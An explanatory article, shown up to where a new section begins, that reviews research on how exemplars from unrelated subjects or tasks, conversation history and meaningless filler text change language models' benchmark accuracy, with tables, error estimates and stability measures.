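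Three of the scores are also below the 25% chance level, which points to extraction failures unless something steered the models towards wrong options. Correctly answered questions about law or marketing give a model no reason to avoid the right option, and because the experimenters shuffled the options, even a model that always answered "B" would have scored about 25%. Gemini Flash's score of 12.8% is unlikely to be due to chance, since guessing on 198 questions in each of three runs would average 25%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The evidence is weaker for Claude Sonnet at 19.0% and GPT-4o mini at 20.5%.

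A rough calculation shows how many of Gemini Flash's answers the program must have failed to read. The score is the share of answers it could read, *r*, multiplied by the accuracy of those answers, *a*:

$$0.128 = r \times a$$

If the readable answers were no better than guesses, *a* was 0.25 and the program could read about 51% of all answers. If they were as accurate as the model's answers without exemplars, *a* was 0.476, the program could read only 27%, and the model would have lost none of its ability to choose the right option. If *a* was between these two values, about half to three quarters of all answers were unreadable or missing.

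Repeating the task description before the target question removed most of the loss. Gemini Flash rose from 12.8% to 43.8% with the same kind and amount of non-science material before the question. As a share of the original drop, the recovery is:

$$\frac{43.8 - 12.8}{47.6 - 12.8} = \frac{31.0}{34.8} \approx 89\%$$

The same calculation gives 92% for GPT-4o, 87% for Gemini Pro, 86% for GPT-4o mini and 77% for Claude Sonnet. Claude Haiku recovered 60%, but it had lost only five points.

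The description seems to help because it is close to the target question, and repeating it adds little. In an extra test of Gemini Flash with 16,000 tokens of non-science exemplars, accuracy was 18.0% with the description only at the top, 44.1% with it only before the target question, and 44.3% with it in both places. This is a problem for the 73% figure, which combines the effects of adding exemplars and moving the description away from the question. In the zero-shot baseline, the description came directly before the question, and the experimenters then put the exemplars between them.

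The recovery does not show exactly how much of the loss came from extraction failures, because a reminder just before the question may also have helped models stay on task. To separate these effects, someone would have to grade the original responses by hand and count those in which the model chose the right option.

The subject of the exemplars hardly matters once the description is repeated next to the question. With the description only at the top, the six models averaged 37.9% after science exemplars and 27.6% after non-science ones, a gap of about 10 points. With the description repeated, the averages were 44.1% and 43.4%, and both GPT models did slightly better after the non-science exemplars. So most of the apparent harm from non-science exemplars depended on the instructions being thousands of tokens away from the question.

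The models still lost two or three points from their zero-shot average of 46.2%, and other long texts had effects of a similar size. Hankache and colleagues also filled prompts with shuffled passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein*, or with real conversations between other people and chatbots. In both cases, the description came right before the target question. At 64,000 tokens, the models averaged 44.8% after the novels and 41.5% after the conversations. Length alone therefore did little harm, at least when the text was a novel. The average after the non-science exemplars was 43.4%, between those two. These differences are small for a test with 198 questions, and individual scores often varied by two to four points between runs.

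### Five exemplars from unrelated subjects

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found much smaller losses with short prompts. They tested whether minor changes to a benchmark would alter the ranking of models on public leaderboards, using the 14,042 test questions of MMLU and 11 open models with between about 3 and 70 billion weights. In one experiment, they replaced the usual five exemplars from the question's own subject with five from unrelated subjects. They excluded closely related subjects, such as college mathematics for a question on high-school mathematics.

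The software compared the probabilities of the four letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done, so the models wrote no answers and extraction failures were impossible. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | No exemplars | Five from the same subject | Five from unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 54.5 | 56.8 | 54.9 |
| Yi-6B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| Yi-34B | 73.4 | 76.4 | 73.9 |
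| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 62.4 | 59.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 53.5 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8 | 45.9 | 44.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.1 | 55.1 | 52.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 53.1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 65.4 | 68.8 | 66.3 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 61.1 | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| Average | 56.5 | 58.8 | 56.8 |

All 11 models did worse with exemplars from unrelated subjects than with matched ones, by 0.3 to 2.8 points and 1.9 on average. A second wording of the instructions gave a similar average loss of 2.0 points. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of a single score is only about 0.4 points, so a loss of this size in the same direction for every model is almost certainly real. The models' ranking changed little, with only two of the 55 pairs of models switching order under the first wording and one under the second.

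The unrelated exemplars made almost no difference compared with no exemplars at all. The average rose by 0.3 points, and only three models did worse than their zero-shot baseline. All three had received extra training to follow instructions or hold conversations. For most of these models, then, exemplars from the wrong subject were less useful than relevant ones but no worse than none.

Alzahrani and colleagues write that models without such extra training scored about halfway between their zero-shot and matched results, and infer that exemplars supply both formatting and knowledge of the subject. Their figures only partly support this. Unrelated exemplars gave Llama-2-7B a little over half the benefit of matched ones, but gave the other six such models between none and a quarter of it. Averaged over all seven, unrelated exemplars raised accuracy by 0.7 points and matched ones by 2.9, so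 most of the benefit in this test came from having exemplars in the right subject.

They also tried exemplars that showed little except the format. These were very easy questions, written by GPT-4, that any of the models could answer. With three sets of these, average accuracy was 0.4 to 0.8 points below the zero-shot baseline, slightly worse than with real exam questions from unrelated subjects. This makes sense because the scoring software considers only the four letters as answers, so exemplars that only teach a model to answer with a letter have little to add.

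Outside few-shot prompting, too, material from other subjects can seem harmful or helpful depending on the baseline. Liang (2025), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Mimicking Human Learning*, let GPT-4o search pairs of textbooks, mostly from other subjects, while it answered computer science questions. Its average accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with no textbook but 1.4 points higher than with a computer science textbook alone.

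### When every exemplar has the same letter

The genetics exemplar before the chemistry question had the answer B, so a model might simply repeat that letter. Alzahrani and colleagues tested a strong version of this by giving models five exemplars whose correct answers were all in the same position, A, B, C or D. In their results, Yi-34B's score appears to fall from 76.4% to about 50% whichever letter they used, and the average score across all 11 models and four letters appears to fall by 21 points.

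Nearly all of this loss comes from a mistaken comparison. The baseline of 76.4% is Yi-34B's score on the whole of MMLU, but the experiment with fixed letters used only three subjects: college chemistry, college mathematics and a set called "global facts". These are much harder for the models than the average MMLU subject. With five ordinary exemplars, Yi-34B scored 49.3% on the same three subjects, almost exactly what it scored when the exemplars shared a letter. The corrected comparison looks like this:

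| | Accuracy, average of 11 models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary exemplars, all of MMLU (the baseline in the paper) | 58.8% |
| Ordinary exemplars, the three subjects | 39.0% |
| Exemplars that share a letter, the three subjects | 37.6% |

The average loss is therefore 1.4 points instead of 21. The three subjects have 300 questions in total, so a single model's score has a standard error of almost three points, and most of the individual changes could be noise. Llama-2-7B, the weakest of the 11 models, fell from 33.3% to 22.0% when every exemplar had the answer A, a change too large to dismiss easily. A weak model may be influenced by a run of identical letters, but the data do not support the general claim that models follow such patterns.

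Models copied much more when the exemplars included the target question itself. When Alzahrani and colleagues included it with a wrong answer, Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped to 13.2%. Exemplars can therefore push a model below chance even when the software compares probabilities. In this case, though, the prompt gave a wrong answer to the target question, which doesn't happen when a correctly solved genetics problem precedes a question about acids.

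### Why the two sets of results differ

The two experiments' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Hankache and colleagues measured losses against prompts with no exemplars, while Alzahrani and colleagues measured them mainly against prompts with five exemplars from the right subject. The fairest comparison is between the effects of changing only the exemplars' subject. With the task description next to the question, switching from science to non-science exemplars lowered the six commercial models' scores by 0.7 points on average. Switching from matched to unrelated exemplars lowered the 11 open models' scores by 1.9 points. The second switch was a bigger change of subject, since the matched exemplars came from exactly the right subject and most of the "same-domain" science exemplars did not. An effect of one or two points would fit both results.

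The number of exemplars accounts for part of the remaining difference. Five short exemplars leave the task description close to the target question, while several hundred put it very far away. But even the shortest prompts in the NatWest experiment, which had about 30 exemplars, lowered average accuracy from 46.2% to 38.8% with science exemplars and 36.3% with non-science ones when the description appeared only at the top. When the description was repeated after the exemplars, the averages at that length were 44.2% and 44.5%, respectively. Neither experiment tested five exemplars with written answers, so it is unclear how few are enough to cause the problem.

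The scoring method matters at least as much. Suppose a model has correctly worked out that the answer to the acid question is C, but is about to write it in LaTeX. It might give the backslash that begins `\boxed{C}` a probability of 0.90, the letter C 0.06, and each of the other letters 0.01. Software that compares only the four letters would pick C and award the point. Software that reads the written answer would find LaTeX where it expected a plain letter and might award nothing, even though the model's answer is the same. Some of the failures that brought Gemini Flash down to 12.8% therefore could not have shown up in the other experiment.

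The probability method is not better for every purpose. A user in a conversation receives the model's written answer, and a program that passes the answer to other software may depend on its exact format. An unreadable answer is a failure in both cases, although the remedy is to repeat the instructions rather than find exemplars from another subject. Comparing letters can also miss harm to the reasoning that a model writes before it chooses, because the models in the MMLU experiment could not write any.

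The two experiments also used different target questions and models. The six commercial models scored between 36% and 55% on GPQA Diamond without exemplars, and irrelevant exemplars probably disrupt a model's answers more easily on questions it can barely answer than on those it answers reliably. Neither experiment varied question difficulty while keeping the scoring and the prompt the same.

Newer models have superseded all the models in both experiments, so the exact losses may no longer apply. Detecting an effect of one or two points in current models would require more questions than GPQA Diamond has.

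## Exemplars from a different task, which can harm or help

Exemplars from another subject changed accuracy by only a point or two when the instructions were next to the target question. Exemplars from another task can have much larger effects, harmful or helpful. In one experiment, a model scored 61 points below its matched baseline when commonsense questions preceded arithmetic problems. In another, eight fixed exemplars from unrelated tasks raised the average scores of older models by about a third.

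### Commonsense exemplars before arithmetic

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave seven exemplars about everyday life to text-davinci-002, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3. Each was a multiple-choice question followed by a short line of reasoning and the letter of the answer. One question was what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, and the answer given was the blotter, because none of the other options absorbs ink.

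An arithmetic problem followed, from one of two benchmarks. AQUA-RAT has 254 test problems with five options each, so its answers are letters, as in the exemplars. MultiArith has 600 problems that call for a number. Both prompts therefore had a task mismatch, but only the one for MultiArith had a format mismatch as well. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Prompt | AQUA-RAT (letter) | MultiArith (number) |
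|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| No exemplars, but the words "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Commonsense exemplars with reasoning | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| Matched exemplars with reasoning | 39.0 | 88.2 |

The commonsense exemplars lowered scores by 7.1 points on AQUA-RAT (a relative drop of 18%) and 61.2 points on MultiArith (69%) compared with matched exemplars. Compared with no exemplars, they raised scores by 9.5 points on AQUA-RAT and 9.3 on MultiArith, which was more than half of the benefit of matched exemplars on AQUA-RAT and about an eighth on MultiArith.

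Kojima and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the answer format, but the benchmarks also differ in how well the exemplars' reasoning suits them. The commonsense solutions work by comparing options, which a model can imitate on AQUA-RAT but not on MultiArith, which has no answer options. In one MultiArith example, the model had to work out how many points some friends earned for recycling 14 pounds and 2 pounds of paper, at one point for every 4 pounds. It answered 3 in a single sentence with no calculation, when the correct answer is 4. The same model solved 78.7% of these problems when the prompt asked it to think step by step, so it could do the arithmetic. The exemplars seem to have stopped it from writing out the working.

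Each prompt ran only once. The 61-point gap is too large for that to matter, but the 7-point gap on AQUA-RAT is less certain because a score on 254 questions has a standard error of about three points.

### Conversations that change task

A chat user who asks for some summaries and then for help with algebra creates a task mismatch without writing any exemplars. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, imitated this with six earlier turns of one task, all with correct answers, followed by a question from another. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on MMLU's abstract algebra questions, in per cent, against the zero-shot baseline:

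| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (matched) | +16.2 ± 5.5 | +0.3 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 14.9 | +32.9 ± 12.1 |
| Summaries of news articles | −10.4 ± 11.3 | −7.6 ± 4.5 | −19.3 ± 1.2 | −22.6 ± 7.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | +1.8 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.1 | −13.1 ± 4.6 | +12.2 ± 5.6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 ± 11.9 | −7.6 ± 2.7 | −12.3 ± 4.4 | −8.5 ± 6.0 |

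Most of the switches lowered accuracy, but film reviews raised Mistral's. These percentages represent small changes in the number of correct answers. The test has 99 questions, and Mistral answered 21 correctly with no history, fewer than the 25 or so expected from guessing. The 22.6% fall is a loss of about five correct answers, and the 12.2% rise is a gain of two or three. The error bars appear to reflect variation between runs with different histories. They leave out the uncertainty from having only 99 questions, which for Mistral's score is about four percentage points, or four questions. The paper also reports two different results for Llama after questions about tweets. For the same history length, its accuracy is 12.3% lower in the main results and unchanged in a separate table.

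Some answers could not be extracted from the models' text, which adds to the uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues scored written answers, and on multiple-choice questions GPT-3.5 and Mistral tended to give more unreadable ones after a change of task. GPT-3.5 gave seven unreadable answers to the algebra questions even with no conversation history. With earlier turns from the same task, it got about five more answers right, so better formatting alone could explain the gain.

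Switching from algebra to film reviews had much less effect. The review test has about 1,070 items, and the models classified 87% to 92% of them correctly with no history. Six turns of algebra lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.3%, well beyond what noise would explain, but raised Mistral's by 1.3% and changed the two GPT models' accuracy by less than 1%. Summaries and questions about tweets changed every model's accuracy by less than 3%. This fits the idea that irrelevant context does more damage on questions a model can barely answer, although algebra and film reviews differ in many ways besides difficulty.

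A change of task can also help with free-text answers. GPT-4's answers to questions about tweets scored 25.6% higher on overlap with a human answer when they followed film-review turns than when there was no history. Turns from the same task raised the score by 35.8%. The film-review turns end in one-word answers, so they may simply have made GPT-4's answers shorter.

### A measure that needs no correct answers

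Accuracy is unknown for most real conversations, because nobody has marked the answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of sensitivity that needs only the model's own probabilities. Let $u$ be the target question, $h$ the earlier turns, and $r^*$ the answer the model gives to $u$ with no history. The sensitivity is the average, over questions and histories, of a log ratio:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}\right]$$

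Suppose a model answers the acid question with C, at a probability of 0.45, and six earlier summaries lower that probability to 0.15. With natural logarithms, this question contributes

$$\log \frac{0.45}{0.15} = \log 3 \approx 1.10$$

A value of zero means the history made no difference to the original answer, and a negative value means it made that answer more likely.

For Mistral, the measure roughly followed accuracy on the algebra questions. It was 3.13 after summaries, which lowered accuracy, and 0.83 after film reviews, which raised it. For Llama, the measure did not follow accuracy. It was highest, at 31.51, after matched algebra turns, which changed accuracy by only 1.4%, and was 5.23 after summaries, which lowered accuracy by 19.3%.

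Two features of the formula could produce this. First, the original answer may be wrong, as it was for 72% of the algebra questions with Llama, and a history that makes a wrong answer less likely does no harm. Second, the formula uses the probability of the answer's full text, which is a product over all its tokens, so a new layout or a shorter explanation can make the original text extremely unlikely even if the chosen letter stays the same. The measure shows that a history changed a model's behaviour, but not whether the change was for the worse. Gupta and colleagues could not calculate it for the two GPT models because they did not have access to the necessary probabilities.

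### How the baseline changes the verdict

Film reviews improved Mistral's algebra accuracy, but less than matched algebra turns did. Its scores correspond to about 21 correct answers with no history, 24 after film reviews and 28 after matched algebra turns. Accuracy after film reviews was 12% higher than the zero-shot baseline and about 16% lower than the matched one.

A follow-up from March 2026 uses the matched baseline throughout. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, tested models that accept images, with three text tasks (film reviews, mathematics questions from MMLU and questions about tweets) and three image tasks (two kinds of questions about pictures, and caption writing). The earlier turns contained one, three or five exemplars with correct answers. The switch cost is the relative change in the score $E$ when these come from another task:

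$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{E_{\text{switch}} - E_{\text{same}}}{E_{\text{same}}}$$

Kawarada and colleagues argue that a zero-shot baseline mixes the change of task with other effects of having a history at all, such as a longer prompt and more or fewer format failures. Their results depend strongly on the direction of the switch. The table gives the average change after five exemplars, in per cent:

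| Model | Text exemplars, image question | Image exemplars, text question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | −35.5 | −4.5 |
| Gemma-3n | −42.7 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | −29.0 | −0.8 |
| Pixtral | −19.0 | −3.2 |

The paper suggests that a long text history overwhelms the models' processing of images. But the baseline uses matched exemplars, and when those have one-word answers, they also teach the model to be brief. On one set of picture questions, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 1.69 words per answer after matched exemplars and 3.69 after MMLU questions. One answer changed from "yes" to "Yes, the leaves are large", which the scoring marked wrong. In other cases the content changed too, for example from "soccer" to "playing catch". The paper reports no zero-shot scores, so a 35% loss might mean that text exemplars made the model worse at looking at pictures, or only that it never learned the expected answer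 style.

The 2024 study uses "task interference" to mean performance below the zero-shot baseline, while the 2026 study uses it to mean performance below the matched baseline. A model could therefore show interference by the 2026 definition and still perform better with the exemplars than with none.

### Biology exemplars that a model wrote itself

The most surprising result in favour of irrelevant exemplars comes from Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, a paper revised in 2025. They started from an existing technique called analogical prompting, in which the model first makes up some problems similar to the target question, solves them, and then solves the target question, all in one response. They changed the instruction so that GPT-3.5 wrote irrelevant problems instead. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

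| Exemplars GPT-3.5 wrote | GSM8K | MATH | Five other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the question | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Random mathematics, or the same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, of any other type | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Random biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems, and the other tasks include logical deduction, sorting words and using a person's schedule to work out when they were free. On GSM8K, biology exemplars, such as an account of photosynthesis, led to scores 3.8 points higher than relevant exemplars did, and the scores were higher in all three runs. On the other reasoning tasks, biology exemplars led to scores 1.5 points lower.

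The explanation Qin and colleagues offer is that GPT-3.5 made more mistakes in the relevant exemplars. A problem that resembles a hard question tends to be hard itself. They checked 50 exemplars of each type for the MATH questions by hand and found that 62% of the relevant ones were correct, against 86% of the random mathematics ones. They then moved the exemplars into the prompt, where they could edit them, and replaced the answers with ones from GPT-4, which were mostly right:

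| Exemplars | GSM8K, own answers | GSM8K, GPT-4's answers | MATH, own answers | MATH, GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.2 | 75.2 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Random mathematics | 72.0 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 40.0 |

Better answers in the exemplars raised all four scores, and replacing the answers with random numbers lowered all four by 1.0 to 3.6 points. On GSM8K, relevant and random exemplars ended up with almost the same score, which supports the conclusion that accuracy matters more than relevance. The MATH results support it less well, because relevant exemplars scored 2.2 points below random ones with GPT-3.5's own answers but 4.4 points above them with GPT-4's. The scores seem to come from 500 questions, so the 4.4-point lead could be partly noise, but it suggests that relevance helps on hard problems once the exemplars are correct.

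The check left out biology exemplars because it is hard to judge whether an explanation of photosynthesis is "accurate" in the same sense as a sum. Qin and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 write a small set of biology exemplars and another of mathematics exemplars, verified both by hand, and used the same sets for every question. Scores with the biology set were 77.9% on GSM8K and 34.9% on MATH, compared with 75.7% and 36.8% with the mathematics set. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.8% on GSM8K with the biology set and 75.8% with the mathematics set.

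This last test comes close to an ordinary few-shot prompt whose exemplars differ from the question in subject, task and format, and it showed no clear harm compared with exemplars from mathematics. However, the mathematics exemplars were also random, which made them a weaker comparison than exemplars similar to each question. There was no zero-shot baseline, so both sets might have helped, or neither. In the main experiment, the model wrote the exemplars itself, and telling it to write relevant ones changed their difficulty and error rate as well as their relevance. A developer's exemplars are usually correct whatever their subject, so the 3.8-point advantage of biology is a poor guide to their effect.

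### Fixed exemplars that raise accuracy on new tasks

Some researchers deliberately put exemplars from other tasks into a prompt. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2024) placed the same eight exemplars, a prefix they call TAPP, before every question, whatever the task. Each exemplar has an instruction, an input and an answer, and comes from a classification task whose instruction lists the permitted answers. In one, the task is to decide whether an "agent" or a "customer" spoke a line of dialogue. No two exemplars share an answer, which makes it harder for a model to benefit from copying one of the answers.

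On 119 tasks that did not appear in the prefix, from title writing to word analogies, TAPP raised the average score over the zero-shot baseline by 34.6% for eight base models and by 12.3% for four instruction-trained GPT-3 models. In preliminary tests, it hurt the performance of two other instruction-trained models, OPT-IML and FLAN-T5.

On 12 of the tasks, the largest base GPT-3 averaged 29.7 with no exemplars, 44.2 with TAPP and 56.7 with matched exemplars, so TAPP gave a little over half of the improvement that matched exemplars did. Exemplars retrieved for their similarity to each question also averaged 44.2, the same as TAPP's fixed exemplars. Putting TAPP in front of matched exemplars raised the score to 60.2. Ye and colleagues had chosen tasks where earlier scores varied widely, so these gains may be larger than usual.

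Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, placed a single exemplar from one of ten tasks before questions from five others. They chose the exemplar closest in meaning to the target question, so it was more relevant than a random one would have been. Averaged over all 50 pairs of tasks, accuracy rose relative to the zero-shot baseline by 107% for Llama-2-7B, 18.6% for Llama-2-13B and only 3.2% for GPT-3.5.

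The 107% gain came almost entirely from the model giving more answers in a readable form. With no exemplars, Llama-2-7B scored 4.6%, 4.2% and 8.0% on three sets of four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. When Chatterjee and colleagues restricted the output to the permitted answers, Llama-2-7B averaged 41.6% with no exemplars and 41.3% with one from another task, so the gain disappeared. For Llama-2-13B, the gain shrank to 4%, with average accuracy rising from 58.2% to 60.6%. GPT-3.5's smaller gain came entirely from one target task, classifying the sentiment of financial news. Its average on the other four tasks fell by about a point.

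With the exemplars, the average for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which gave readable answers more often to begin with, fell from 54.0% to 49.5%. Almost any exemplar can greatly help a model that cannot produce an answer in the right form, but a model that already can has little room to benefit and can get worse.

### What separates harm from help

The results by pair of tasks show how much the answer format matters. Four of the five target tasks had lettered options, and so did three of the ten exemplar tasks. The other seven exemplar tasks called for words or for a sequence of grammatical tags. Averaging the accuracies of Chatterjee and colleagues over these groups gives the following, in per cent:

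| Model and scoring | No exemplar | Exemplar with lettered options | Exemplar with another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, permitted answers only | 42.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, permitted answers only | 57.3 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, written answers | 47.6 | 50.8 | 42.3 |
| GPT-3.5, written answers | 72.9 | 73.4 | 71.0 |

All four models did better than their zero-shot baseline after an exemplar with lettered options and worse after one with another format. The effect was smallest for GPT-3.5, the strongest of them. Extraction failures can't explain the first two rows, because the software allowed only valid letters. A format mismatch can therefore make a model choose the wrong option, as well as write the right one in an unreadable form. The tasks with lettered options also resemble the target tasks in other ways (one consists of easier science questions), so format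 may not account for the whole effect. In the image experiments, changing the answer format clearly hurt GPT-4.1 mini at three and five exemplars, but didn't consistently hurt the other three models.

Clear instructions also help. The commonsense exemplars before MultiArith came with no description of either task, whereas every exemplar in TAPP has one. When Chatterjee and colleagues removed the description of the exemplar's task but kept that of the target task, average accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 56.4% to 51.6% for Llama-2-13B. But instructions are not enough by themselves, since accuracy still tended to fall in the conversations about summaries and algebra, which had instructions in every turn.

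The similarity of the two tasks only partly explains the effect of the exemplars. Gupta and colleagues had four chatbots rank their tasks by similarity and found that the rankings were only weakly related to the losses in performance. All four ranked film reviews as the furthest from algebra, yet summaries harmed the performance of Llama and Mistral more than film reviews did. Kawarada and colleagues found no extra loss in performance when the exemplars and the target question needed different amounts of reasoning.

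It is also unclear why some irrelevant exemplars do much more harm than others. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own exemplars before the questions about when a person was free, it scored 60.0% with relevant ones, 57.1% with biology and 44.3% with problems of any other type, even though biology was just as unrelated to the questions. The choice of individual exemplars within a task can matter even more. Llama-2-7B scored between 33% and 66% on the four sets of multiple-choice questions after commonsense exemplars that were close in meaning to the target question, but 0.0% on all four after random exemplars from the same commonsense benchmark. A score so far below chance suggests that the answers were unreadable, but both kinds of exemplar showed the same answer format, and Chatterjee and colleagues suggest only that the model may have become confused.

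## Stable averages and changed answers in recent models

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. If irrelevant text turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the average doesn't change. Each of those changes is an answer flip, which can't be detected from average scores alone. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) looked for answer flips in eight recent models. Irrelevant text usually changed a model's average accuracy by no more than two points, but on a small share of questions it greatly changed the model's chance of being right.

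### Made-up words before a question

Most of these results come from meaningless text. Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, such as "qzdk" and "wzkco", and left out any that were common in English. From these they made ten passages of 10,000 tokens each (roughly 3,000 made-up words) and put one passage in a separate message before the question. The passages contain no facts, answer format or worked solution that a model could borrow, so they isolate the effect of irrelevant text. But they resemble exemplars much less than a solved genetics problem does.

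The questions came from four benchmarks: 500 from MMLU-Pro, 190 from GPQA Diamond, 500 from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and 500 from SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times with no passage and 20 times with one of ten passages (twice per passage). GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the final answer in each response was correct. Answers in an unexpected format could still count, so the extraction failures behind the largest drops in older models should matter little here.

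The models ran with reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be turned off. The prompt asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation", and in the published examples GPT-5.4 gives its answer first. In the main results, therefore, the models often chose an option before working through the question.

### Average change, INS and WTD

Let $s_{i0}$ be a model's chance of answering question *i* correctly with no added text, and $s_{ij}$ its chance after passage *j*. With *M* passages and *N* questions, the change on one question and the average change over all of them are

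$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0} \qquad\qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i$$

Gains and losses cancel in $\Delta$. Instability (INS) prevents this by ignoring the sign of each change:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the worst-affected *K* per cent of questions. With the changes sorted from the largest loss to the largest gain, and *m* the number of questions in that share,

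$$\text{WTD}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Zhang and colleagues set *K* to 10. Suppose a test has ten questions and irrelevant text affects only two of them:

| Question | Chance without the text | Chance with the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 to 10 | any value | the same value | 0 |

The average change is 0 because the gain and the loss cancel. INS is (0.5 + 0.5)/10 = 0.10. The worst 10% contains only the second question, so WTD is 0.5.

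INS can still miss some sensitivity because $\Delta_i$ is already an average over the ten passages. If five passages raised a question's score from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other five lowered it to 0.1, its $\Delta_i$ would be zero.

Sampling noise, by contrast, inflates both measures. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of answering a question correctly with or without the made-up words. Its scores over two sets of 20 attempts will still differ by 0.125 on average, and all of that difference would count towards INS. Noise affects WTD even more, because WTD picks out the questions with the largest apparent losses. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew imaginary "with" and "without" groups from the answers given with no passage, calculated both measures for these groups, and subtracted the average result. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, noise accounted for 16.8 percentage points of the raw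 WTD of 28.9%, more than half. For Mistral Large 3, it accounted for only 12.1 points of 65.3%.

As a check, they used half of the answers to find the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the losses. The losses were slightly higher in most cases, 15.6% for GPT-5.5 and 61.7% for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA. The 95% intervals were wide (7% to 24% and 40% to 75%) but did not overlap.

### Eight models compared

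The table gives the results after made-up words on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy is without the added text, the change is in percentage points, and INS and WTD are in per cent after the noise correction:

| Model | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Accuracy, GPQA | Change, MMLU-Pro | Change, GPQA | INS, MMLU-Pro | INS, GPQA | WTD, MMLU-Pro | WTD, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | 63.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
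| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 63.1 | −2.1 | −0.8 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 57.3 | 0.0 | −0.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | 70.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 15.9 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | 54.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | 50.7 | −3.6 | −3.0 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | 63.4 | −0.6 | −2.1 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
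| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | 57.2 | +2.3 | +8.5 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest model overall. Its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its WTD never exceeded 12.2%. Mistral Large 3's average accuracy changed by only 3.0 points on GPQA, but its WTD there was 53.2%. The worst 10% of GPQA is 19 questions. On their own worst 19 questions, GPT-5.5 would give about two fewer right answers after made-up words, and Mistral Large 3 about ten fewer.

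The table also allows a rough estimate of how much each model gained and lost. INS is the sum of the average gains and losses, and $\Delta$ is the difference between them, so

$$\text{gains} = \frac{\text{INS} + \Delta}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{losses} = \frac{\text{INS} - \Delta}{2}$$

On GPQA, this gives Mistral Large 3 gains of about 4 points and losses of about 7. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained about 11 points and lost only 2.5, so its high INS mostly reflects questions that it answered better with irrelevant exemplars in the prompt. It isn't clear why. On SimpleQA, by contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell by 5.9 points and its INS was 6.9%, so nearly all the change was loss. Averages stayed stable in most cases, but not all.

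A low INS can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 had an INS of 1.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with, so it had few correct answers to lose.

### Twenty earlier questions from the same benchmark

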